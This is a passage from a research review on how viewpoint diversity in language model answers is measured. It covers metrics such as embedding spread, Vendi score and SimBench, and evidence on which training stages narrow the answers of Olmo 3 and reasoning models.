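A human baseline can help show how high a good coverage score should be. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, suggest comparing a set of model responses with an equally large set of human ones. On creative tasks such as thinking of uses for a rope, one sample of human responses included close matches for only about 89% of the responses in another, so 0.89 is a more realistic target than 1 for such tasks. Researchers could apply the same idea to contested questions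 by checking how many of one group's viewpoints a second group of the same size mentions.

### Spread across many answers

To measure answer spread, researchers put the same question to a model repeatedly and compare the answers. The cheapest method uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content receive similar lists. The similarity of two lists is usually the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical texts and around 0 for unrelated ones. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) takes ten answers to each prompt and computes

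spread = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of answers

For three answers with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the spread is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 3, or 0.2.

Whether 0.2 is a lot depends on how much people's answers differ. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between two answers from the same model and 0.657 between answers from two different people. In the formula above, these correspond to spreads of 0.143 and 0.343. The gap appeared in all 13 languages tested. It also appeared with a different embedding model and with a measure that counts shared four-character sequences instead of using embeddings.

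The gap also appears when similarity is measured by counting shared characters, which is reassuring, but this doesn't show how much of the gap is due to wording. Two answers can support strict gun laws in quite different words, and two opposing answers can differ by only one word, as in "the government should restrict gun ownership" and "the government should not restrict gun ownership." *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* first tried average embedding similarity as a measure of variety among opinions, but dropped it because it was too sensitive to vocabulary. The replacement combines features such as sentence length, sentence patterns, word pairs and function words, adjusted for the length of the text. These features measure style even more directly than embeddings do. The association the paper found between diversity and accuracy may therefore be partly, or mostly, an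 association between varied phrasing and accuracy.

A better embedding model may not solve the problem with wording. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* tested four models on mathematics, two built for general text and two for code, and the problem remained. *More Is Not More* (2026) tries to remove irrelevant variation before comparing responses. A language model extracts the opinions from each response and discards factual statements, practical advice and hedging, then the embedding model compares what is left. This should bring the measure closer to opinions, but it could also delete a phrase like "many people reasonably disagree", which a study of openness to other views should keep.

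#### Counting contradictions

A natural language inference model can help distinguish sentences that have nearly identical wording but opposite meanings. It estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A contradiction score is the average probability of contradiction over all pairs of answers.

Suppose the inference model makes no mistakes and a chatbot answers a question ten times, arguing for strict gun laws five times and against them five times. The ten answers form 45 pairs, and 25 of these conflict, so the score is 25/45, or 0.56. If the chatbot argues for strict laws nine times and against them once, only 9 pairs conflict and the score is 0.20.

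The score is 0 if all ten answers argue for strict gun laws, but also if all ten set out both sides fairly, because balanced answers don't contradict one another. So if contradiction falls during training, the answers may be covering either fewer viewpoints or more. The score also misses differences between views that don't conflict, such as supporting gun laws to prevent suicides and supporting them to prevent robberies.

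#### Effective numbers

The Vendi score, an effective number of different items, is calculated from the similarities between texts. As *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it, one puts the similarities of all n answers in a table, divides every entry by n, and calculates the table's eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarise its structure. They add up to 1, so they can be treated like probabilities:

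Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The sum runs over the eigenvalues λ. The score is 1 when all n answers are identical and n when they are completely dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026).

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. In the multilingual study, one model's answers had a similarity of 0.857, which gives eigenvalues of about 0.93 and 0.07 and a Vendi score of 1.29. Two people's answers had a similarity of 0.657, which gives a score of 1.58. Two people's answers to the same question count as fewer than two different answers because they are about the same subject, whether or not the people agree. If the similarities come from embeddings, the Vendi score has the same problem with wording.

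Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a sample, starts from categories instead. If p is the share of the sample in each category, then

Hill–Shannon diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

A model that gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a diversity of about 2.8, so its answers are nearly as varied as if it chose evenly among three. If reinforcement learning changes the probabilities to 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05, as in the earlier example with β = 0.5, the diversity falls to about 1.6. All three answers still occur, so a count of distinct answers would show no change.

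In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to the claims that 27 models make about the world. They ask each model about a topic in 200 ways, for instance by requesting an essay. A language model splits the responses into separate claims, and an inference model groups claims that imply each other. Each value of p is the share of claims in one group.

The size of the sample matters, because a varied model keeps producing new claims long after a repetitive one has run out. With equal samples, the repetitive model would look better than it should. Wright and colleagues therefore estimate how complete each sample is from the number of claims that appear only once (f₁) and exactly twice (f₂) among n claims:

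completeness = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

With 100 claims, of which 20 appear once and 10 appear twice, completeness is about 0.80, meaning the claims seen so far make up about 80% of what the model would go on to produce. The researchers cut the samples down to the same completeness before comparing them.

Grouping claims by meaning handles paraphrases better than raw embedding distance does, but in checks of the grouping, about 14% of the claims left out of a group belonged in it. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out more generally that Hill's formulas ignore how similar the categories are. A ban on handguns, a ban on all guns and no restrictions count as three categories, even though the first two are similar.

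When applied to claims, the measure is also only a rough measure of viewpoint diversity. A person's date of birth counts as much as a moral position, and the procedure doesn't remove false claims, so a model could raise its score by making up facts. The procedure also pools claims from many responses, so a high score could mean that each response makes many different claims or that the responses differ from one another.

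### Predicting how people divide

Disagreement prediction is easier to measure, because surveys record how people actually answered. The usual measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual shares:

distance = ½ Σ |actual share − predicted share|

The distance between a model's predictions and a group's actual answers runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for no overlap. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, even though the model predicts that nobody will choose an answer that 10% of the group chose. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting separately whether a model leaves out any answer that people gave.

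A model's errors on different groups can also cancel out in the overall result. In another of their examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose option A, but a model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its overall prediction of 50–50 is correct, so the overall distance is 0, although the distance for each group is 0.6.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, turn total variation distance into a score by comparing the model with a guess that all answers are equally popular:

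score = 100 × (1 − distance of the model's prediction / distance of the equal guess)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than the equal guess scores 0. In the 70–20–10 example, the equal guess has a distance of about 0.37, so the model scores about 73 even though it leaves out the minority answer.

This version fails on the most contested questions. When people split evenly, the equal guess is exactly right, so the formula divides by zero. When they split 40–30–30, the equal guess is off by only 0.067, so a model that is off by 0.1 scores −50. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average distance of the equal guess over the whole dataset, so an error of a given size lowers the score by the same amount on every question.

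SimBench combines 20 datasets, some of which contain personality questionnaires or factual quizzes rather than contested questions. For the quizzes, the task is to predict how many people get the answer right. A change in the overall score could therefore come from datasets that don't concern contested questions.

Comparisons between a base model and its tuned version also depend on how predictions are obtained. Hu and colleagues use the probability of each answer option for base models, but ask tuned models to write down percentages because this gave much better predictions for those models. This is a sensible way to find out what each model can do, but Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating option probabilities, sampled answers and stated percentages as interchangeable. A gap between a base model and its tuned version may partly result from the change of method.

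### Length and AI judges

Longer answers can include more viewpoints. If each paragraph presents one view, a one-paragraph answer on gun control covers only one of the six views, even if the model would have added the others in a longer answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effects of length and hedging on their ratings to future work. A study of capability training should therefore report answer length before and after training, or hold it fixed. Otherwise, training that makes a model wordier might appear to make it more open-minded.

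AI judges make most of these measures affordable, but they tend to overcount viewpoints. When human raters checked 100 of PluralEval's matches, they agreed with the AI matcher 80% of the time, and most of its errors were accepting an opinion that was on the same topic but subtly different. A lenient matcher gives more undeserved credit to vague answers, so it skews comparisons between models unless their answers are equally vague, though Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons are unaffected because the matcher treats all models alike. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models also overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a text contains and misread concessions, where a writer grants a point to the other side before rejecting its conclusion.

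Poole-Dayan and colleagues built an automated version of their benchmark for 15 political questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is given a participant's written opinion and that person's ratings of other answers, then predicts their rating of a new answer. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Using the person's average rating of the other answers as the prediction was almost as accurate, with an average error of 0.70.

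The paper reports that the automated and human rankings of models have a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. But this test replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so seven of the eight models kept their human scores in every run. If all eight are ranked by the paper's predicted scores, the correlation is only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the automated judge ranked first. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The automated benchmark seems useful for ranking one new model against others that people have already rated, but much less reliable for replacing human ratings entirely.

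### Why neutrality is not coverage

Whether an answer leans towards one side is separate from how many viewpoints it represents, though discussions of balance often treat neutrality and pluralism as the same thing. A chatbot that declines to discuss gun laws is neutral but represents no viewpoints. One that explains all six viewpoints and then says it finds the case for stricter laws more convincing may still seem slanted. Measures of slant also usually have two ends, Democratic and Republican in the United States, so an answer can be even-handed between the parties and leave out four of the six views.

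Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their OvertonScore results with an earlier study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in which people judged pairs of answers for political slant. Across the models and questions in both studies, the correlation between OvertonScore and closeness to neutrality was −0.41, so models that covered more views tended to look less neutral.

The comparison covers only seven models and 15 questions. With seven data points, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.41 runs from about −0.89 to +0.50, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. This is too uncertain to establish a trade-off between neutrality and coverage. The reason to measure them separately is that they are defined differently. For the same reason, developers' tests that compare answers to matched left-wing and right-wing prompts can't replace a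 measure of coverage.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OvertonScore | Whether the people who hold each view feel that one answer represents them | Views that nobody holds; views absent from the sample of participants |
| PluralEval | How many of a crowd's views a model expresses, and how many of its own views match the crowd's | Whether people feel represented; what a single answer covers, when it pools several |
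| Embedding distance | How much the text of repeated answers varies | The difference between new wording and a new view |
| Contradiction score | How often repeated answers take opposite sides | Balance within an answer; views that differ without conflicting |
| Vendi score | The effective number of different texts, given a measure of similarity | Whatever the measure of similarity misses |
| Hill–Shannon diversity of claims | The effective number of different claims across many responses | Whether claims are true, or are viewpoints at all; how similar they are |
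| Total variation distance and SimBench score | How closely a model predicts the way people divide | Small groups left out entirely; whether the model presents those views to users |
| Slant ratings | Whether an answer seems to favour one political side | How many views it contains |

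## At which stage of training do a model's answers become alike?

According to the most detailed study so far, a model's answers become alike mostly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not during preference tuning, which earlier researchers usually blamed. For that study, Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied the answers were from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks. Reinforcement learning seemed to reduce this variety very little, but the models that received only reinforcement learning also learned very little, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

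### The earlier case against preference tuning

Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and others, which found that RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both to the same prompt and to different prompts. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the loss of diversity in both RLHF and DPO to reward maximisation.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, studied conceptual diversity rather than repeated answers to one question. They had each language model simulate a population of individuals in two areas where psychologists have plenty of human data, then related the variation within individuals to the variation across the population. No model was as diverse as people, and preference-tuned models were generally less diverse than versions with only instruction fine-tuning. This suggests that preference tuning somewhat reduces diversity.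 But because the comparison starts from models that were already fine-tuned, it can't show how much diversity the fine-tuning had removed.

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) followed two earlier Olmo models from their base versions through SFT and DPO, and the newer of the two through RLVR as well. At each stage, the models wrote 50 stories for each of 53 prompts. DPO reduced the variety of the stories the most.

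### Three routes from one base model

The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 in several ways from the same base model and released the intermediate versions, which let Karouzos and colleagues compare three training routes.

The Think route produces a reasoning model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million chains of thought generated by the teacher models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct route uses the same three methods in the same order to produce an assistant that answers directly. Its SFT examples left out the reasoning and came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO. It produced six models, which differ in what they were rewarded for (mathematics, code, following precise instructions, or a mixture) and in how long they were trained.

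If Think's and Instruct's answers become less varied at different stages, the cause is probably their training examples, since their training methods are the same. RL-Zero indicates the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times. The table shows how much the average embedding distance between answers changed, in percentage points of the base model's spread, averaged over the 15 tasks.

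| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Spread left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost nearly all of the variety it would lose at SFT, while Instruct lost less at SFT and much more at DPO. Both ended with about a third of their original variety, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training examples determine when and how sharply a model's answers narrow, but not how much they narrow in total.

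Think and Instruct are hard to compare directly because Instruct's SFT stage started from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model. The Think model had 38% of the base model's spread, and Instruct's examples raised that to 62%. So the −38 in the table combines a large loss from Think's examples with a partial recovery from Instruct's. The recovery is good evidence that SFT can widen the range of a model's answers as well as narrow it. But nobody knows how much spread Instruct would have lost if it had started from the base model.

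Ettinger and colleagues designed the Think training sets to cover general conversation as well as mathematics, code and instruction following, so Think's SFT stage isn't purely capability training either. The 62-point loss could come from the worked solutions, the conversations, or the fact that only two teachers wrote them all.

### The value-laden questions

One of the 15 tasks used prompts from PRISM, a collection of prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots, many of which are about values. On these prompts, Think's spread fell by 78%, from 0.408 in the base model to 0.091. Almost all of the fall came at SFT, which reduced the spread to 0.100.

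Karouzos and colleagues explain this by saying that two teachers can't represent the range of perspectives such questions need. Two of their other results make that explanation hard to accept without more evidence. Instruct drew on more sources but also ended with 22% of the base model's spread on PRISM. Think's spread fell even further, by 80%, on one set of news summaries, where perspectives on values hardly matter. The explanation could still be right, since Instruct may have inherited its narrowness from Think, but the loss was not limited to contested questions.

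Some of the lost variety was probably not worth keeping. A base model often fails to answer the question, and an AI judge preferred Think's answers on PRISM to the base model's in about 94% of comparisons. PRISM also includes prompts that aren't contested. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found many purely factual ones, such as one asking for the current immigration rate, and filtered them out when building its own test from PRISM.

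Karouzos and colleagues also didn't measure viewpoint coverage, and they say their method can't identify which perspectives a model has lost. The spread of Think's answers would also have fallen if the model had learned to set out both sides of every question, as Llama 2's chat version often did.

#### Answers that are alike but contradict one another

Think's answers on PRISM have similar embeddings, but they still contradict one another slightly more often than they agree, as measured with a natural language inference model. A score of 1 means that contradiction and agreement balance, and higher scores mean more contradiction. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95.

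The two measures can disagree because embeddings often don't capture differences in position. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think's answers reflected different positions or were merely inconsistent.

Think's score may instead reflect the order in which answers present their points. The inference model compared sentences by position, the fifth sentence of one answer with the fifth of another. If two answers present both sides of a dispute in a different order, their fifth sentences may contradict each other even though the answers make the same points overall. The score is also only 0.04 above the balance point, so it is weak evidence that many viewpoints survived.

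### Switching off the chain of thought

Writing out a long chain of thought might itself steer a model towards one answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty chain of thought, which made them answer immediately. On PRISM the spread of answers barely changed, from 0.091 to 0.102. Accuracy changed much more, falling by 18 percentage points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, and by about 30 on harder geometry problems. The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the model's learned parameters, and that users can't undo it by turning reasoning off.

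The paper reports that this held for every task, but its figures show that the summarisation tasks were an exception. Spread rose on all three, and on summaries of Reddit posts it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may have come mostly from bad summaries. The conclusion still holds for value-laden questions, with the reservation that these models were not trained to answer without thinking.

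The study measured only final answers, so it did not count any opposing view that Think considered in its chain of thought and then dropped.

### Wrong answers or real variety?

The answers become less spread out partly because the model makes fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss this explains on six tasks with checkable answers by comparing the spread among all 16 answers with the spread among the correct ones.

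On GSM8K, for example, Instruct's spread was 0.094 lower than the base model's among all answers and 0.061 lower among correct answers. This suggests that about 65% of the loss (0.061/0.094) came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest from there being fewer wrong answers.

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Real narrowing, from these averages | Real narrowing, as reported |
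|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% across three mathematics tests |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The averages roughly match the reported shares except on MBPP. There, the averages suggest that most of the loss was real narrowing, while the paper reports that most of it was not. The HumanEval figure is also uncertain because the base model solved at most 23 of the 164 problems in 16 attempts, which left few correct answers to compare.

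Still, the share clearly varies a great deal between tasks, and PRISM has no answer key from which to work it out.

### Is reinforcement learning harmless?

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's spread on average, and 95% on PRISM. This could mean that SFT reduces the spread and reinforcement learning doesn't, or that these models lost little because they learned little. Their accuracy helps distinguish the two explanations.

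| | GSM8K | Geometry | IFEval | HumanEval | Spread on PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56% | 21% | 45% | 2% | 0.408 |
| RL-Zero, six models | 50–61% | 21–24% | 46–60% | 1–67% | 0.367–0.400 |
| Instruct | 80% | 43% | 82% | 81% | 0.090 |
| Think | 93% | 51% | 79% | 88% | 0.091 |

On mathematics, the RL-Zero models were barely better than the base model, and one was worse. Their wide spread of answers is therefore weak evidence of how reinforcement learning would affect that spread if it made a model as accurate as Think.

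Two of the six models improved a lot on at least one test. One of them, which was rewarded for following instructions, went from 45% to 60% on IFEval, and the spread of its answers on that test rose, even among correct answers. It also kept 98% of the base model's spread on PRISM. This is the strongest evidence in the RL-Zero results that reinforcement learning can improve a model without much loss of spread, though the model was still far less accurate than Think or Instruct.

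The other, a code model with extra training, rose from 2% to 67% on HumanEval and kept 97% of the spread on PRISM. But it improved by less than two points on MBPP, which also tests writing short Python programs, so it may mostly have learned to write its answers in the form that HumanEval's checker accepts.

The 93% average also includes some large losses. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, the spread of the model trained on a mixture of rewards fell from 0.319 to 0.155, nearly as low as Think's 0.146. (The Vendi score fell only from 2.2 to 2.0 for both models, so the size of the loss depends on the measure.) On PRISM, the two RL-Zero models whose answers the AI judge most often preferred to the base model's also lost the most spread, about 10% each. This is consistent with models losing spread as they learn to answer well, but six models are too few to establish a pattern.

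Instruct's reinforcement learning stage is more informative because the model did learn during it. Its accuracy on geometry rose from 23% to 43%, while the spread of its answers to PRISM's value-laden questions fell only from 0.096 to 0.090. But SFT and DPO had already removed three quarters of the spread, so reinforcement learning may have had little left to remove.

### Where other studies agree and conflict

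Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, followed the same OLMo 2 model as Peeperkorn and colleagues and reached a different result. They used a separate base model to measure how hard each of ten answers to a prompt was to predict from the ones before it, with a deduction for incoherent text. On general instructions, the average score fell from 0.481 in the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. About three quarters of the drop came at SFT, and only about 2% at RLVR.

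The results may conflict because the teams prompted the base model differently. Peeperkorn and colleagues began every story with the first few words of a human-written one, which kept the base model on task. Khoriaty and colleagues gave it only the bare prompt. A base model may continue a bare prompt in many irrelevant directions, and if those disappear after SFT, the change would be measured as a loss of spread caused by SFT. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it may be incomplete, because Karouzos and colleagues also used story prompts and found that SFT reduced spread far more than DPO did on both the Think and Instruct routes.

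Fortier, Chen and West (2026) avoided the problem in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* by leaving the base model out of their comparison of stages. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models. For most requests, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 after SFT, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly. The models had up to 70 billion parameters, so the pattern isn't confined to small models like those Karouzos and colleagues studied.

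Larger models from other developers also produce less varied answers after training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found that the instruction-tuned versions wrote substantially less varied stories. It didn't compare any versions in between, so it doesn't show which stage of training caused the drop.

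The sampling settings also limit what can be concluded from the Olmo 3 results. Karouzos and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.6, which makes a model favour its most probable words. At the recommended setting of 1.0, the base model's spread was about 14% higher. That difference is small compared with a 62-point loss, but they checked only the base model. Sixteen answers are also too few to detect a view that a model gives once in a hundred attempts.

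### Is it the method or the examples?

If the examples used in SFT narrow a model's answers, developers can choose better examples. Fortier and colleagues are pessimistic about this approach because they think the base model already has strong preferences, which SFT reveals and strengthens.

Their evidence comes from asking models for metaphors about time. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 that answered requests for metaphors, none of them about time. The model then most often compared time to a river. After they added one example that compared time to a sandwich, river was still the most common answer, at 48%. They got the same effect without training by putting a cheerful assistant's greeting before the request. The Llama base model then compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and Olmo 3's base model compared it to a thief in 85%.

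This is good evidence that some convergence is present before SFT, but much weaker evidence that developers can't change it, because the model needed only five to seven copies of the odd metaphor to learn it, and real training sets contain millions of examples. A preference for river metaphors is also very different from a preference for one side of a political dispute.

In other experiments, the training examples matter more. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT could make answers either more or less varied, depending on the model and dataset. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) suggests that the arrangement of the examples also matters. An Olmo model came to rely on a few ways of reasoning when its training set contained many but didn't vary them within each problem, though it largely kept its variety when the examples showed different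 ways of solving the same problem. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teachers, but on this evidence that may not help much unless several of them answer the same questions.

The most direct evidence on contested questions comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who put 550 value-laden questions to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. SFT changed the models' positions early, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, training a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations increased neutrality by 38 percentage points, while training it on a set of synthetic instructions barely changed neutrality and increased support by 15 points.

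Bhatia and colleagues say that ordinary preference tuning changes these positions little afterwards, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express similar values. That seems a little too strong, since one preference-tuning method raised support by 27 points on climate change, a larger change than the synthetic instructions had produced on immigration.

Preference tuning can narrow a model when the examples favour one side. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models on everyday dilemmas that set one cultural value against another, such as individualism against collectivism, and always marked the same side as better. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made that side dominant, including on topics absent from training. The models also became worse at arguing for the other side on request. When they failed, they usually also failed to recognise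 which answer fitted the requested view. Further training on recognition alone restored much of their ability to argue for the other side, while leaving their default view mostly unchanged.

Neither team tested training on mathematics or code alone. Their results make a convincing case that one-sided examples narrow a model's answers to contested questions, whichever training method a developer uses, but they don't show that worked solutions to problems with one right answer would do the same.

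## What does training to reason do to a model's handling of disagreement?

Reasoning models tend to underestimate how much people disagree, yet they consider more alternatives while they think. These findings come from different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. The first comes from asking a model how a group of people divides over a question. The second comes from counting the alternatives a model considers as it looks for the right answer to a problem and rejects the candidates that fail. Neither task measures how many views the model would give a user who asks about gun laws. Studies closer to that question mostly find that extra thinking changes little.

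### Estimating how people divide

The main evidence that reasoning models handle disagreement badly comes from Ni and colleagues. They compared DeepSeek's R1 family of reasoning models with ordinary assistants that share the same base models, at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used five datasets of people's judgments about whether a post contained hate speech, whether it expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, and which chatbot answer was more helpful. Each model estimated what share of people would choose a given label, with and without worked examples in the prompt, for a total of 50 comparisons.

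On some items, between a third and a half of people disagreed with the majority. For these items, the reasoning model came closer to the real division in only 18% of comparisons. On a random sample, which included many items that people agreed about, it came closer in 62%.

| Comparison | First model closer, random items | First model closer, divided items |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model against ordinary model | 62% | 18% |
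| Ordinary model told to reason against the same model answering directly | 72% | 70% |
| Reasoning model made to think longer once against the same model stopping by itself | 65% | 60% |
| Reasoning model made to think longer twice against the same model stopping by itself | 72.5% | 57.5% |

Chain of thought itself doesn't seem to be the problem, since it improved the ordinary models' estimates. The researchers also made the reasoning models think longer by replacing the marker that ends their thinking with the word "Wait". If thinking were the cause, one would expect this to make the estimates on the divided items worse. It didn't, though it gave no statistically significant improvement either.

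The reasoning models did worse mainly when compared with ordinary models instructed to reason. The next table shows how far off the estimates were on the divided items, in percentage points, averaged over model sizes and datasets.

| | No examples in the prompt | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, direct answer | 26 | 24 |
| Ordinary model, told to reason | 21 | 24 |
| Reasoning model | 25 | 26 |

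The differences are modest, and all the models did badly. The real share on these items always lay between a third and two thirds, so a model that answered 50% every time would never be off by more than 17 points.

This also means that the test on divided items favours any model whose estimates stay near the middle. If reasoning models simply gave more extreme estimates everywhere, they would do worse on divided items and often better on the rest, which is roughly what happened. They might still be able to tell which items divide people, and Ni and colleagues tested this separately by correlating the disagreement a model predicted for each item with the real disagreement. The reasoning models were not significantly worse. Averaged over model sizes, they had the highest correlation of the three groups in seven of ten combinations of dataset and prompt. So they seem to underestimate how much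 people disagree more than they fail to notice which items people disagree about.

To find out why, the researchers read 40 cases in which R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different estimates. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the labelling guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3 took people's different backgrounds into account. Both models had the same prompt, which included an instruction to consider cultural and social differences. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code teaches a model to focus on the objective parts of a prompt. If so, R1 would be applying a habit learned from problems with checkable answers to matters of opinion. But the sample was small, and the researchers chose these cases because the two models disagreed, so the 85% is not an estimate of how common the habit is.

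### Imitation or reward?

Four of the five reasoning models that Ni and colleagues tested never went through RLVR, although Ni and colleagues attribute the poor estimates to it. DeepSeek trained the 671-billion-parameter R1 with reinforcement learning, then distilled it into the smaller models by SFT on answers R1 had written. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) lists the 70-billion-parameter version as a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.3's ordinary assistant, the same model that Ni and colleagues compared it with.

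Reasoning models failed to come closer in 41 of the 50 comparisons on divided items. Only ten of the 50 involved R1, so at least 31 of the failures came from models that learned to reason by imitation. Training on worked solutions is still capability training, so the result is relevant. It also fits AbstentionBench, where scores fell much more after models imitated reasoning traces than after a light RLVR stage. But it can't establish that rewarding correct answers has the same effect.

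Distilled models also follow instructions less reliably. Zhao and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter model met all of a prompt's requirements 77% of the time on IFEval, compared with 90% for the assistant it came from. For s1.1, one of the models that did badly on AbstentionBench, the score fell from 77% to 37%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to overlook detailed requirements while reasoning. A model that overlooked the instruction to consider people's backgrounds would estimate disagreement badly even if it retained as much information about disagreement as before.

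The effect of training also seems to depend on what the reward measures. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to reason toward answers that fit a given political profile. The models became better at reproducing opinions in American, European and Swiss politics, although some bias remained. By contrast, *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes trying to predict disagreement with a method from mathematics and coding. A reasoning model made several predictions, and an AI judge chose the one whose reasoning steps looked most correct. The team reports that this does not work yet. Perhaps checking whether the steps are correct does little to identify the best prediction when several labels are defensible.

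### Why knowledge can help while tuning hurts

Hu and colleagues ran SimBench on 45 models as a broader test of how well models predict disagreement. Assistants that do well on knowledge tests also predict people's answers well, but turning a base model into an assistant makes its predictions worse on the questions that divide people most.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. On questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as people became more divided and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people are evenly split, and for a question with two options, 0.8 is a split of about 76 to 24. On questions that divided people more evenly, the tuned models did worse than their base models.

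The researchers attribute this to two opposing effects. They estimate that tuning improved the score by about 6.5 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered it by about 1.7 points by making predictions less spread out. The estimate depends on their statistical model, and part of the gap may exist because they obtained predictions differently from base and tuned models. Tuning here also includes preference tuning, so the loss on divided questions can't be attributed to capability training alone.

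Among eight assistants, overall SimBench scores correlated at 0.939 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. This is compatible with a loss from tuning because the correlation compares assistants with one another, not with their own base models. If a small base model scores 10 on the most divided questions, a large one scores 25, and tuning lowers each score by 5 points, the larger, more knowledgeable assistant still leads by 20 to 5. The overall score also includes many questions on which people largely agree, where tuning helps.

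How well the models predicted people correlated at 0.86 with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but at only 0.48 with those on a test of competition mathematics. Hu and colleagues conclude that predicting people depends more on broad knowledge than on narrow problem-solving. That is plausible, but the difference could be chance. With eight models, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from about −0.34 to 0.89 for mathematics. A correlation between finished models also doesn't show that training for knowledge caused the better predictions.

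Thinking for longer made almost no difference to the scores.

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low and high effort | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with a reasoning budget | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer and chain of thought | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answer and chain of thought | 32.89 | 33.16 |

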